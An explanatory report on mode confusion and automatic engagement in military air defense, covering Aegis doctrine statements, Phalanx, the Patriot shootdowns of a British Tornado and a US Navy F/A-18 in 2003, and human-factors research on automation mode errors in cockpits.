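| What the crew has to remember | Every active statement, and how they overlap | The two modes, the weapons control status and any special areas |

Patriot crews can vary automatic fire by area, through the weapons control status, but an Aegis statement can combine area with speed, direction, identity and IFF reply. If the only danger is a low, fast missile from one coast, an Aegis crew can automate the response to that threat alone.

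This finer control makes the system harder to understand. Patriot's two modes produce four combinations. If an Aegis crew has written *n* statements and can switch each one on or off, there are 2ⁿ combinations, or 1,024 for ten statements. Most of these combinations would never matter, because many statements cover different places or kinds of track. But ten statements form 45 pairs, and the crew should check each pair for an overlap like the one that affected track A.

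Montgomery found that Aegis operators lack confidence in the system partly because they do not understand how the statements interact in its logic. They also know that coastal clutter and changing atmospheric conditions can make the radar report objects that aren't there or miss ones that are. The evidence is slight, since Montgomery cites only one interview, with a former air defense instructor at the Navy's school for surface warfare officers. But an instructor would have seen many crews, and ordinary watchstanders are unlikely to understand the interactions better than the instructor suggested.

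Mode confusion is therefore likely to take different forms in the two systems. A Patriot operator may believe that the battery is in semi-automatic mode when it is in automatic. An Aegis operator may know that Auto-Special is active but be wrong about which tracks it covers. A bright label reading "AUTO" would help the Patriot operator, but the Aegis operator would learn almost nothing from it about whether a particular track is covered.

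### Phalanx, the gun with its own rules

Many warships also carry Phalanx, a 20-millimeter gun for shooting at missiles that have got past the ship's other defenses. It has its own radar and fire control system, so it can find, follow and shoot at a target by itself. Crews can control it from a panel near the gun or from the combat information center.

In automatic mode, Phalanx's computer identifies threats, fires, and assesses whether it has destroyed the target. In manual mode, the computer identifies the threat and recommends firing, and an operator fires. Phalanx's "manual" mode is therefore closer to Patriot's semi-automatic mode than to manual operation on Aegis. Calfee uses "manual" for a mode in which people do both the targeting and the firing.

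Automatic mode exists because there is very little time to fire. In Calfee's simulation, the gun has a range of one nautical mile (1.85 km). A missile flying at about the speed of sound covers that distance in five to six seconds, and one flying three times as fast covers it in less than two. Calfee allowed even an "aggressive" simulated officer up to 15 seconds to decide what an aircraft was. Ordering each burst is hardly practical at these speeds unless the operator has already decided to fire before the missile comes within range. In 1987, two missiles badly damaged the frigate USS Stark, whose defenses did not act in time.

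Stopping the gun is also harder than stopping a missile. Phalanx fires 3,000 to 4,500 rounds a minute. In the two seconds an operator may need to recognize a mistake and react, it can fire 100 to 150 rounds, which no command can recall. A crew also can't assume that inhibiting the missiles makes the gun safe, because the switch that Montgomery describes acts on the vertical launchers.

The best-known accident occurred on 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War. Iraqi forces fired an anti-ship missile toward the battleship USS Missouri, which released chaff, a cloud of small reflective strips that can draw a radar-guided missile away from its target. The nearby frigate USS Jarrett reportedly had its Phalanx gun in automatic mode, and the gun reportedly fired at the chaff. A few rounds hit Missouri, but no one died. The British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down the missile.

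Jarrett was not an Aegis ship, so the accident is not evidence against doctrine statements. It does show a danger that the conditions in the worked example would not remove. An IFF check would not have prevented the burst, because chaff has no transponder and can't reply. The burst was dangerous because a friendly ship was in the line of fire, so a useful condition would have concerned what lay near or behind the target rather than the target's identity. It is less clear why the gun treated a drifting cloud as an incoming missile, and the usual short accounts of the incident do not explain it.

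## How did automatic engagement become Patriot's default?

A default mode is the mode a system is in unless someone changes it. Software, doctrine or a unit's own procedures can set it. The public evidence on Patriot is mostly about doctrine. The Army already preferred automatic mode before Patriot could engage ballistic missiles, although the threat from those missiles is the usual explanation for the move to automatic mode.

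| Year | Position on automatic mode | Targets concerned | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Crews should not use it | Aircraft | A participant's recollection |
| 1987 | Preferred, but unit procedures decide | Aircraft | Field manual |
| 1991 | Crews use it in combat | Ballistic missiles | A later account |
| 1997 | Crews should use it | Ballistic missiles | Field manual |
| 2002 | Default | Ballistic missiles, possibly all targets | A later account of a field manual |

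### From a prohibition to a preference

Hawley worked on development studies for Patriot from the late 1970s until the Army fielded the system in January 1984. He recalls that some people in the Army wanted automatic to be the preferred mode, but the studies suggested it was unsuitable against aircraft because the engagement logic handled ambiguous tracks poorly. The first tactical guidance directed crews not to use automatic mode. The Army kept it because it was available from Safeguard and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies.

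By February 1987, the Army's position had changed. In one passage of its field manual, the Army leaves the choice of mode to unit procedures, but in a later passage on launch decisions at the battalion, it calls automatic "the preferred engagement mode". The Army could recommend one mode and still let units choose the other, but a unit with no strong view would probably have followed the recommendation.

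Patriot first gained a limited ability to engage ballistic missiles in upgrades that began in 1988, so the Army's 1987 recommendation of automatic fire applied to aircraft. Hawley's studies had found automatic fire unsuitable for those targets. The Army also preferred automatic identification, and this combination of modes left the least to the operators.

It is unclear how automatic mode went from being prohibited in 1984 to being preferred in the 1987 manual. That manual replaced a June 1984 edition, which may have contained the guidance Hawley remembers. The Army may have reversed its position within three years, or the prohibition may have been a separate instruction that remained in force for some units. Hawley published his recollection 33 years after Patriot was fielded, but he had worked directly on this question.

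The Army's stated reason was the "anticipated intensity of future conflicts". It expected large numbers of attacking aircraft, and a full battalion had up to 192 missiles ready to fire (six batteries, each with eight launchers carrying four missiles). If an operator in semi-automatic mode needed 10 seconds to check each aircraft and order a shot, twelve aircraft would take two minutes, enough time for an aircraft flying at 0.25 km per second to cover 30 km. In a war on that scale, a commander could reasonably fear that a cautious crew would lose the airfield it was defending.

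### How the 1991 Gulf War made automatic fire normal

Iraq's Scud missiles gave crews a much stronger reason to use automatic mode. According to Hawley, semi-automatic mode did not give them enough computer support to engage ballistic missiles, so they switched to automatic. He describes the first Scud engagement as the start of a new era of "lethal autonomy".

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) had earlier described a more gradual change, in which crews moved "by degrees" from manual to supervisory control as the Army added automation to deal with more sophisticated threats. This account fits the 1987 manual better than a sudden change in 1991 does. The war still mattered because it gave the Army combat experience with a mode it had already recommended.

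After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army was confident in Patriot. Kahn and colleagues write of its "consistent success" in the war, while Hawley writes more cautiously of its "seeming success" against Scuds. This confidence probably influenced the choice of default more than the number of Scuds Patriot had actually destroyed.

Hawley also mentions anecdotal reports of "close calls" in 1991, when errors in classifying or identifying tracks in automatic mode nearly led to fratricide. He does not say how many there were or describe any of them. No friendly aircraft was lost in these cases, so commanders could see the war as a success despite the warning signs. Hawley thinks that success made the Army complacent and led it to rely too heavily on automatic mode.

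The U.S. Army nevertheless had good reasons to worry about ballistic missiles. In its 1997 manual, the Army called them "perhaps the most alarming air threat" outside Europe and the former Soviet Union, and listed 15 countries that had deployed them. It believed that several of these countries, including Iraq, also had chemical weapons.

The manual focuses particularly on the ports and airfields where US forces would arrive at the start of a campaign. Troops, supplies and headquarters would be crowded together there, so a single missile that got through could kill many people and delay the whole operation. The Army therefore expected to deploy Patriot early, as it had in Saudi Arabia before the Gulf War. It also feared that missile attacks on cities would weaken public and international support for a campaign.

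So a crew that hesitated could do serious harm. This supports the 1997 instruction to use automatic mode against ballistic missiles, if the computer has classified them correctly. The argument is much weaker for aircraft, because they give the crew more time and are harder to identify.

### Did the 2002 default cover every target?

According to Kahn and colleagues, Patriot's "default" in the Army's May 2002 manual, FM 3-01.85, was to fight in the "automatic engagement mode". They give ballistic missiles as an example, which suggests that the default also covered other targets.

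However, the only passage they quote concerns ballistic missiles. It explains that crews have very little time to decide once the system classifies a target as one. The Army had given nearly the same reason in 1997 for using the "automatic TBM engagement mode", so the 2002 passage may have continued an existing rule for ballistic missiles.

Kahn and colleagues also contrast automatic engagement with "manual or automatic identification mode". This confuses the engagement mode with the identification mode, so their summary doesn't show which targets the default covered.

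The general preference for automatic mode in 1987 is further evidence for a broad default. Kahn and colleagues also cite the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, which found that the Army preferred automatic mode because it let the system operate faster. Their account does not limit this finding to ballistic missiles.

However, both the 1997 instruction and Hawley's name for the setting used in the F/A-18 shootdown refer specifically to ballistic missiles. The crews that used semi-automatic mode in other friendly fire incidents in 2003 may have been following a separate default for other targets or departing from a general default.

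The default certainly covered ballistic missiles. The evidence that it covered only them is somewhat stronger than the evidence that it was broader, but the wording of the 2002 manual outside the quoted passage could easily change that judgment.

### How a default influences a crew

A default determines what happens when nobody acts. It matters most when a crew is overloaded, surprised or unsure, because people are most likely to do nothing then. If two operators are still arguing about an eligible track when time runs out, the mode the battery was left in determines whether it fires.

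The default also affects who has to justify a decision. If an officer switches a battery to semi-automatic because friendly jets are returning, and a missile then hits the port, the officer will have to explain why the battery was not in the mode the Army had recommended. An officer who leaves the battery in automatic doesn't have to give a reason beforehand, even though the same jets are at risk. Officers may therefore keep the default even when their own judgment favors a change.

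A crew can also forget a setting that nobody on the shift chose. If the battery was already in automatic mode when they arrived, the crew may never have discussed whether that mode still suited the traffic overhead.

Training then reinforces the default. Crews that mostly practice in automatic mode get better at monitoring it and worse at running engagements themselves. Hawley notes that operators who lose hands-on practice are slower to notice an abnormal situation and take control. This makes switching to semi-automatic riskier, which gives commanders another reason to stay in automatic.

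These effects are plausible, but the evidence for them in Patriot crews is indirect. In 2004, Hawley and colleagues at the Army Research Laboratory examined the 2003 shootdowns at the request of Major General Michael Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss, the home of Army air defense training. They read documents from the official inquiries, interviewed knowledgeable people, and watched crews train and operate. They did not compare crews that had different defaults, so they couldn't separate the effect of the default from that of poor training or inexperience.

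### What crews learned before 2003

Hawley describes the culture of Patriot units as "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." Users believed that Patriot would not confuse an aircraft with a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile. An operator who believes this has little reason to question a track's classification, especially with only seconds to do so.

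The Army's board of inquiry into the shootdowns criticized training for emphasizing "rote drills" over judgment. According to Hawley, units taught crews to fight an air battle much as they taught them to pack up, move and set up the equipment. Crews practiced a routine until they could perform it correctly. Evaluators tested them on that routine, so a crew could pass without ever having dealt with a misleading track.

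Drills help when a crew has no time to work out a response from scratch, but they help much less when the situation only looks like the one the crew has practiced. For example, a crew could perform every step of a ballistic missile drill correctly against a track that was not a ballistic missile. Hawley borrows the word "experiosclerosis" from the researchers Klein and Pierce to describe crews who think they are ready for combat because they are good at routines.

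After the Gulf War, Hawley writes, the Army also reduced the experience level of operating crews and the amount of training they received. Its personnel practices often placed inexperienced people in key positions in the battery and battalion control shelters. He gives no figures, but the board of inquiry also concluded that crews were trained to too low a standard for such a lethal system.

Much of this evidence comes through Hawley, who had opposed the use of automatic mode and had reason to feel vindicated. Some of his quotations from the board come from classified reports, so outsiders can't check their context. Kahn and colleagues make similar criticisms of training, but they rely partly on Hawley's work. Hawley thinks the operators largely did what the Army had trained them to do, so he doesn't mainly blame them.

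### Warnings that did not reach the crews

In 1992, Hawley was working on a project about automation in command and control at Fort Bliss. He reviewed the research on how people work with automated systems, compared it with his experience of Patriot, and concluded that the Army would run into trouble if it kept using automatic mode as it had in the Gulf War. He raised this with the people who developed the system and its training but "got nowhere".

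He also wrote a paper applying the research to air defense, "The Human Side of Automation: Lessons for Air Defense Command and Control". The original version was unpublished. The project ended late that year, and Hawley moved on to other work.

After the 2003 shootdowns, Hawley gave his 1992 paper to the senior officer who had led the Army's inquiry. A warrant officer on the investigating team later told him that it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the war. In 2005, Hawley published a technical report with Mares and Giammanco on the problems people have in supervising automated systems. Because the report appeared after the shootdowns, it isn't evidence of exactly what he had predicted in 1992. In any case, the Army could use a review of research from other fields to anticipate what kinds of mistakes Patriot crews would make, but hardly how often they would make them.

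The Army's own tests provided more direct evidence. Hawley reports that Patriot misclassified tracks in a series of operational tests, and that tests after the Gulf War produced some of the same kinds of incidents as in 2003. He does not give the tests' dates or number. Developers looked for technical solutions, such as better ways to recognize aircraft that do not answer IFF queries, but software upgrades did not fully solve the problem. Information about the problem also did not reach operator training or unit procedures.

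The Army's MANPRINT program, which was supposed to consider soldiers' abilities and limits during equipment design, began after the first Patriot units were in service. Its early reviews of Patriot concentrated on things like controls, displays and symbols, and often relied on questionnaires and interviews with expert users. Hawley includes his own professional community among those who missed the larger problem, which was that operators were becoming supervisors without the expertise for that job.

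When tests did reveal operator mistakes, officials often dismissed them as training issues to fix later, but most were never fixed. The Army also assumed that operators would compensate for Patriot's known errors in classifying tracks, but it never tested whether they could.

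## What happened in the 2003 Patriot shootdowns?

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews had to catch the system's classification errors in combat. They failed to do so twice within eleven days, shooting down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 and killing three aircrew. Between the two shootdowns, a US Air Force F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to it.

| | Tornado, 23 March | F-16, 24 March | F/A-18, 2 April |
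|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Anti-radiation missile | Unclear | Ballistic missile |
| IFF result | No reply | Unclear | Unclear |
| Communications | Radio relay through another battery | Unclear | Batteries in contact with their battalion |
| Engagement mode | Disputed | Automatic, according to one weak source | Automatic against ballistic missiles |
| Time to decide | About one minute | Unclear | Seconds |
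| Human action | The crew fired, or did not stop the shot | The pilot fired at the radar | The tactical director ordered launchers to ready |

### How often Patriot fired

The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) reports that Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and destroyed all nine. Hawley adds the two friendly aircraft, for a total of 11 engagements by US units, 18% of them fratricides. But *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004), a short article about an investigation by the television program "60 Minutes", reports three attacks on friendly targets in 12 uses.

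The higher count probably includes the F-16 incident, but there the pilot fired at the battery, and there is no good evidence that the battery launched anything. Eleven is therefore the better count of Patriot's shots.

The 18% figure comes from only 11 engagements, 2 of which were fratricides. If each engagement carried the same independent risk of fratricide, the 95% confidence interval for that risk would be about 2% to 52%. A pilot's risk on any one flight was much lower than 18%. Coalition aircraft made more than 41,000 flights, and Patriot shot down about one aircraft for every 20,000. Many of those flights probably never came near a battery, so the risk was higher for those that did.

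### False missiles before the invasion

Weeks before the war, crews in Kuwait saw Patriot display missiles that did not exist. In *Blue On Blue*, Riggs (2004) describes an incident he witnessed there as a television reporter attached to a Patriot battalion. Soldiers in the battalion's operations center were watching the symbol of an incoming ballistic missile when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in and yelled at them not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs's team that they had almost shot down a Navy F-18.

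Riggs distinguishes two errors. Sometimes the radar showed a missile where there was nothing, and sometimes it showed a friendly aircraft as a missile. An officer wrote daily reports about the problem and said they went to higher command. Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce the false tracks in the training software, so crews could not practice telling them from real ones.

A Patriot battery in Jordan had false tracks too. An internal Army report quoted by Riggs found that nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait, and that telling them could have reduced the problem. Riggs also reports that nobody warned coalition aircrews.

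The soldiers told Riggs they had never seen tracks like these before, but Patriot had a similar problem in 1991. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*, Patriots fired at phantom targets during the Gulf War, and an Army official admitted in 1992 that electronic noise from US systems was involved.

False tracks also made crews doubt real ones. After a battery shot down the first Iraqi missile on 20 March, a soldier in its control station told Riggs's team that he had at first wondered whether the missile was real.

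### The Tornado

The fullest official account of the first shootdown is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the findings of the Royal Air Force's Board of Inquiry. The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot missile hit it at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March. It was still 22 March in Britain, so some accounts give the earlier date. Both crew members, named in Royal Air Force records as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams, died instantly.

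The battery was watching for ballistic missiles when its radar picked up the Tornado. As the jet began to descend toward its base, its flight profile met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the screen showed one coming straight at the battery. The battery sent an IFF query and got no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defense, which the rules of engagement allowed.

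The criteria were very broad because they covered many anti-radiation missiles from around the world. The Board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. Narrower criteria would have carried some risk if Iraq had acquired an unexpected missile, but a descending jet would have been less likely to meet them.

The Board also found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado because its flight path was changing. The crew could not have known this. If the track had been a real missile and they had waited, it could have destroyed the radar and perhaps killed them.

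#### Why did IFF not protect the Tornado?

The battery's equipment for Mode 4, the encrypted IFF query, was working. A Mode 4 reply would have prevented the classification and the shot, but the Board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault. The most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit might not display. Ground crew had found the IFF working before the flight, and the navigator checked the switches at the right times, but the Board found no firm evidence that the IFF had answered any query during the mission.

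The battery also had no codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The Board thought the missing codes made the accident more likely. A Mode 1 reply could have stopped the shot if the fault in the aircraft affected only Mode 4, but the codes would have made no difference if the whole IFF system had lost power.

A procedure existed for aircraft whose IFF had failed, but a crew could use it only if they knew about the failure. The Tornado instead followed the published speeds and heights for returning to the base. The Board noted that the aircraft might have taken a different route if the planners had considered where the Patriot batteries were and where their missiles could reach.

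#### What the crew could not see

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached their battalion by radio through a neighboring battery. They had no data link of their own and did not see the wider air picture. The Board suspected that this also made it harder for them to obtain the Mode 1 codes.

With the full picture, the crew might have seen that the track was one of a pair of aircraft. The Cove, an Australian Army website, notes that the other Tornado's IFF was working and that the pair was following the airspace rules. A crew that knew this would have been more likely to override the computer's classification.

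Philip Coyle, the Pentagon's former head of operational testing, said that joint tests in the early 1990s had found communications problems of this kind when air defense systems tried to tell friend from foe (Government Executive, *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003).

#### Which mode was the battery in?

The Ministry of Defence does not say which engagement mode the battery that shot down the Tornado was in. It says the crew "launched the missile" and had a minute to decide whether to engage, which fits semi-automatic mode best. Kahn and colleagues claim that a person confirmed the shot in some of the 2003 incidents. This also suggests that the Tornado battery was in semi-automatic mode, because the F/A-18 batteries were in automatic mode and the Tornado is the only other known shootdown.

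However, slides from a May 2004 course on MIT OpenCourseWare describe the shootdowns as "believed to be in this mode", meaning automatic. Hawley writes that a measure taken after the Tornado's loss let the system "remain in automatic engagement mode", which suggests that batteries were already using it. But he may mean only the setting for ballistic missiles, in which case his remark would not show how the battery handled an anti-radiation missile.

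FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the battery was in "autonomous mode". This refers to the battery's missing links to the battalion, not to automatic fire.

Semi-automatic mode is somewhat more likely, mainly because the Board had witness statements and its summary describes a decision by the crew. If so, requiring a human order to fire did not prevent the shootdown of the Tornado.

#### Two official explanations

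U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, emphasized the aircraft's equipment more. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), it concluded that the Tornado's IFF failure had caused Patriot to misidentify the jet and that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

The British Board accepted that the crew had followed the rules but considered the rules inadequate. Five of its eight groups of contributory factors concerned Patriot: the classification criteria, rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training, the battery's autonomous operation, and its IFF procedures.

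The British explanation is more useful for preventing another accident. Transponders will sometimes fail, so a defense that depends on every friendly aircraft answering will sometimes fire on one. McCarthy (2013) makes a similar argument in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, an MIT thesis on the Tornado shootdown. He analyzes how the parts of the system interacted and why each decision made sense at the time, because investigators who look for a broken part or a mistaken operator often stop once they find one.

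### The F-16 that fired first

On 24 March, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf, Iraq. The aircraft was an F-16CJ, a version used to find and attack enemy air defenses, and its warning instruments indicated that a missile system was about to engage it, according to Stars and Stripes' *Army stands behind Patriot missile system as critics question its value*. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar. The Associated Press' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* (2003) says Central Command reported no US casualties.

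The day after a Patriot battery mistook the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, a friendly jet hit another Patriot battery with an anti-radiation missile. The jet's pilot had a similar problem to the Tornado's attackers. He knew that a radar was tracking him but perhaps not whose radar it was. In the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, Coyle said the pilot may have taken the Patriot for an Iraqi system and "did the right thing."

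The engagement mode is uncertain here too. According to the Los Angeles Times, Coyle expected the Pentagon to examine Patriot's automated mode as a possible cause. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) claims that the crew had taken shelter from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. If so, nobody was at the consoles to stop a shot. But the website gives no source, and a radar lock does not prove that the battery was in automatic mode, because Patriot tracks aircraft in both modes. Central Command's spokesman said only that everyone involved had acted according to their training and that it was unclear whether an IFF failure had played a part.

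### Launchers on standby

The Tornado's loss led to the measure Hawley describes, in which batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby to give commanders a second look.

Commanders could instead have switched the batteries to semi-automatic mode, which also requires a human to act before each shot. They probably preferred standby because semi-automatic mode gave crews too little help against ballistic missiles, and commanders still expected Iraq to fire more.

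In semi-automatic mode, a crew can ready a launcher early and keep studying the track until it must decide whether to fire, but under the standby measure, a crew that wanted to check the track again had to do so before readying the launchers.

### The F/A-18

Shortly after midnight on 2 April, two Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala, in central Iraq, on their way back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk. Lieutenant Nathan White, aged 30, was flying one of them. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) recounts Central Command's summary of what happened next:

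1. A Patriot battery mistook White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile and reported it to the information and coordination central, the battalion's command post.
2. The command post also labeled the track a missile.
3. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front line, detected what it took to be a missile, and its crew concluded that they and the unit they were defending were its target.
4. The command post gave an order, and two Patriot missiles launched.

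According to Riggs, whose unnamed sources identify the second battery as Echo Battery, the crew's screen showed a missile with a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on Echo's own position. The symbol also indicated that several batteries were tracking the missile, and it did not look like any false track the crew had seen.

Each report made the others more convincing. Central Command found that the operators became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". But agreement between radars is strong evidence only if their errors are independent. Suppose each of two radars wrongly reports a missile in 1 of 100 cases. Both will be wrong in 1 of 10,000 cases if their errors are independent, but they could both be wrong in 1 of 100 if a shared cause, such as interference, affects them at the same time.

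#### What did the battalion order?

According to Hawley, the battalion's tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted them to prepare but not fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, and the computer already had a track that qualified, so the first available launcher fired.

Riggs had published much the same account in February 2004. He wrote that an officer at the battalion ordered Echo to bring its launchers "up to operate", which started an automated launch of two missiles. The Washington Post, however, reports that Central Command said the command center ordered the launch.

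Hawley's version is more convincing because he had read documents from the official inquiries, and Riggs's sources described the same kind of order. Central Command may have summarized the order by its effect. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that the investigation found violations of standard launch procedures that the published summary did not explain.

A display of flight data would have shown the crew whether the track was moving as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft. According to Riggs, the Patriot missiles launched before anyone could open that display. A few seconds later, the screens showed a hit, and the soldiers celebrated what they thought was a successful intercept.

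#### The second aircraft

Alpha Battery, about 100 miles to the south, nearly shot down the F/A-18 flown by White's companion. The battery's screens showed the jet first as an unknown track and then as a ballistic missile. Riggs's sources say that Alpha received orders to launch, but its officers waited to examine the flight data and did not fire.

Alpha was further from the apparent missile, so its officers had more time. They were able to use that time, which suggests the battery was not in automatic mode with a launcher ready. It might have been in semi-automatic mode, or its launchers might still have been on standby.

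The next day, Echo's screens showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the battalion and had the authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and held fire. Riggs's sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft. Holding fire was the right choice that day, but a crew that distrusts every track could also let a real missile through.

### Was there a false track, or a misread aircraft?

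There are two explanations for the missile on the screen. In his 2017 account, Hawley describes a false ballistic missile track, later attributed to electromagnetic interference with the radar, that appeared when the aircraft happened to be nearby. In 2007, however, he wrote that Patriot had misclassified the F/A-18 itself as a ballistic missile. Central Command and Riggs's sources also give this explanation.

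A misclassified jet and a false track require different remedies. Better classification criteria might help the computer distinguish a jet from a missile, but they would do less about a false track created by interference. An IFF query might identify a misclassified jet if its transponder was working, but it would get no reply from a false track because there is no aircraft there.

#### How the missile could find an aircraft

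Hawley's explanation for how a missile fired at a false track could hit a real aircraft is based on the design of the PAC-3, a Patriot interceptor that was new in 2003. The PAC-3 destroys its target by colliding with it, so it needs a very precise aim at the end of its flight.

The ground system first sends the interceptor toward the place where it expects to meet the target. Near that point, the interceptor turns on its seeker, a small radar in the nose, and steers toward the object the seeker detects. Normally this corrects small errors in the ground radar's estimate. On 2 April, according to Hawley, there was no ballistic missile to detect, but the F/A-18 was within the seeker's view, and the interceptor steered into it.

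For this reason, Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged the F/A-18. They had fired at a track that the system classified as a ballistic missile, and the interceptor selected the object it hit only at the end of its flight.

#### Weighing the two explanations

If Patriot had misread the aircraft itself, the ground radar would have guided the interceptor toward the jet from the start. A false track would have had to be, by coincidence, close enough to White's aircraft for the seeker to detect the jet. The near miss at Alpha Battery also favors a misread aircraft, because it seems more likely that Patriot misclassified two jets flying together than that interference produced a separate false track near each of them.

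But interference may still have been part of the cause. According to the Arms Control Association, investigators reported after the war that the many electronic systems on the battlefield had interfered with one another, which could have contributed to the loss of the US fighter. Interference could have distorted the measurements of a real aircraft until the computer classified it as a missile. This explanation would reconcile most of the accounts, although none includes it explicitly.

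Data from the battalion's recorders might have settled the question, but according to Riggs, none was working that night, and soldiers had often complained that the recorders broke down and that spares were scarce.

### Who was to blame?

An Army board of inquiry recommended that the tactical director receive a general officer reprimand, a formal rebuke from a general. According to Hawley, the board faulted him for failing to terminate the engagement after launch and concluded that he had enough evidence at the time to do so.

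To stop the missiles, the director would first have had to realize that they had launched without his intending it. He would then have had to recognize that the track was wrong and get an order to the battery before impact, probably in well under a minute.

Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and called the board's reasoning an obvious case of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable after learning what happened. He traced both shootdowns mainly to the Army's training and command culture.

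Hawley's objection is stronger than the board's case, especially because the reprimand concerned the seconds after launch rather than the arrangement that had made the launch automatic. The board's case has some merit, since the flight data could show that a supposed missile was moving like an aircraft, and Alpha's officers apparently used such data to avoid a second shootdown. But Alpha's officers had more time than the director, and every warning he received indicated an attack on his own soldiers.

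*Machine Failing*, an article on military software accidents, traces responsibility back to software development, arguing that the decisions of procurement officials and contractors "set end-users up to fail". This helps explain why crews faced such errors, but it does not by itself show whether the director could have stopped the missiles.

It is not clear whether he received the reprimand. In December 2004, a Central Command spokeswoman told the Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. The Army may have rejected the board's recommendation, or she may not have counted a reprimand as disciplinary action. White's father, a former Air Force pilot, told the newspaper that he did not hold the soldiers personally responsible.

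Hawley leaves open whether the director did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot in the rush that readying a launcher would make it fire. If he did not know, the battalion had failed to keep him informed of a setting he needed to know for every order he gave. If he forgot, he had received the information, but nothing reminded him of it when he needed it.

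## What is mode confusion, and can design prevent it?

On 2 April 2003, the tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." This would have been harmless in semi-automatic mode, but the system was in automatic mode and the order caused a launch. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, had described this kind of mistake years earlier, mostly in office software and airliner cockpits.

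### One action, several effects

Caps Lock is a familiar source of mode confusion. Someone who types a password with Caps Lock on presses the right keys but gets the wrong letters, and the dots on the screen hide the mistake. Donald Norman, a psychologist who wrote about everyday machines, jokingly advised designers who want more errors to have people do the same thing differently in different modes.

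According to *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the textbook *Behind Human Error*, a mode error requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a machine that interprets the same input differently in different modes. Designers can therefore help users keep track of the mode or make an action do the same thing in every mode.

People usually notice and correct a Caps Lock mistake quickly, but more flexible machines are harder to follow. Sarter and Woods argue in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode* that operators of these machines must choose the right mode, remember which one is active, and keep track of what the machine is doing in that mode. An airliner's autopilot also changes modes without a pilot's command, for example when it reaches a preset altitude. An operator can then make a mode error by failing to intervene.

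Patriot's settings can also change without the crew intending it. For example, the battalion can loosen a battery's weapons control status remotely, and an early version of the interface was prone to accidental changes. *Machine Failing* quotes Hawley's recollection of his user tests: "An insect could land on it even and change the settings." There is no evidence that an accidental change of this kind played a part in the 2003 shootdowns.

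### How well do trained operators know their modes?

Sarter and Woods tested 20 airline pilots in a Boeing 737-300 simulator. Just before takeoff, they asked each pilot how to abandon the takeoff at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically, drives the engines to takeoff power. A pilot who pulls the throttles back must also disconnect the autothrottle, or it will push them forward again. Above 64 knots, pulling the throttles back is enough.

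Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out the disconnection. Three of those 16 noticed the omission when the researchers asked about it directly. The other four pilots gave the right answer immediately, though one of them did not know why the step mattered.

The pilots were volunteers, and describing a procedure is different from carrying it out in an emergency. But inexperience can't explain the result. Only six of the pilots were new to this type of cockpit, so at least ten of the 14 experienced ones also left out the step.

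Some pilots could explain the autothrottle's modes but did not use that knowledge when they needed it. The researchers call this "inert knowledge". It matches one of the two explanations Hawley leaves open for the tactical director's order, that he forgot what it would do.

*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a paper in NASA's archive, traces mode problems to difficulty identifying the current mode, understanding how the machine behaves in it, and predicting mode changes. Each difficulty needs a different remedy. If the director thought the batteries were in semi-automatic mode, he needed a better display, but a label reading "AUTO" would not have helped if he knew they were in automatic mode and didn't know what "ready" would do.

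### The crash of Air Inter Flight 148

On 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter was approaching Strasbourg in darkness and cloud. The captain had briefed a 3.3-degree descent. The aircraft instead descended at 3,300 feet a minute and hit a mountain, killing 87 of the 96 people on board.

The FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, the US aviation regulator's account of the crash, explains that the pilots set the descent with a single knob and read the setting in a single small window. Pressing the knob switched between flight path angle mode, in which the number was an angle, and vertical speed mode, in which it was a rate of descent in hundreds of feet a minute. The table compares the same digits in the two modes, with height losses calculated from the rates of descent.

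| | Flight path angle mode | Vertical speed mode |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the window | −3.3 | −33 |
| Meaning | Descend at 3.3 degrees | Descend at 3,300 feet a minute |
| Rate of descent at the planned approach speed | About 800 feet a minute | 3,300 feet a minute |
| Height lost in 45 seconds | About 600 feet | About 2,475 feet |

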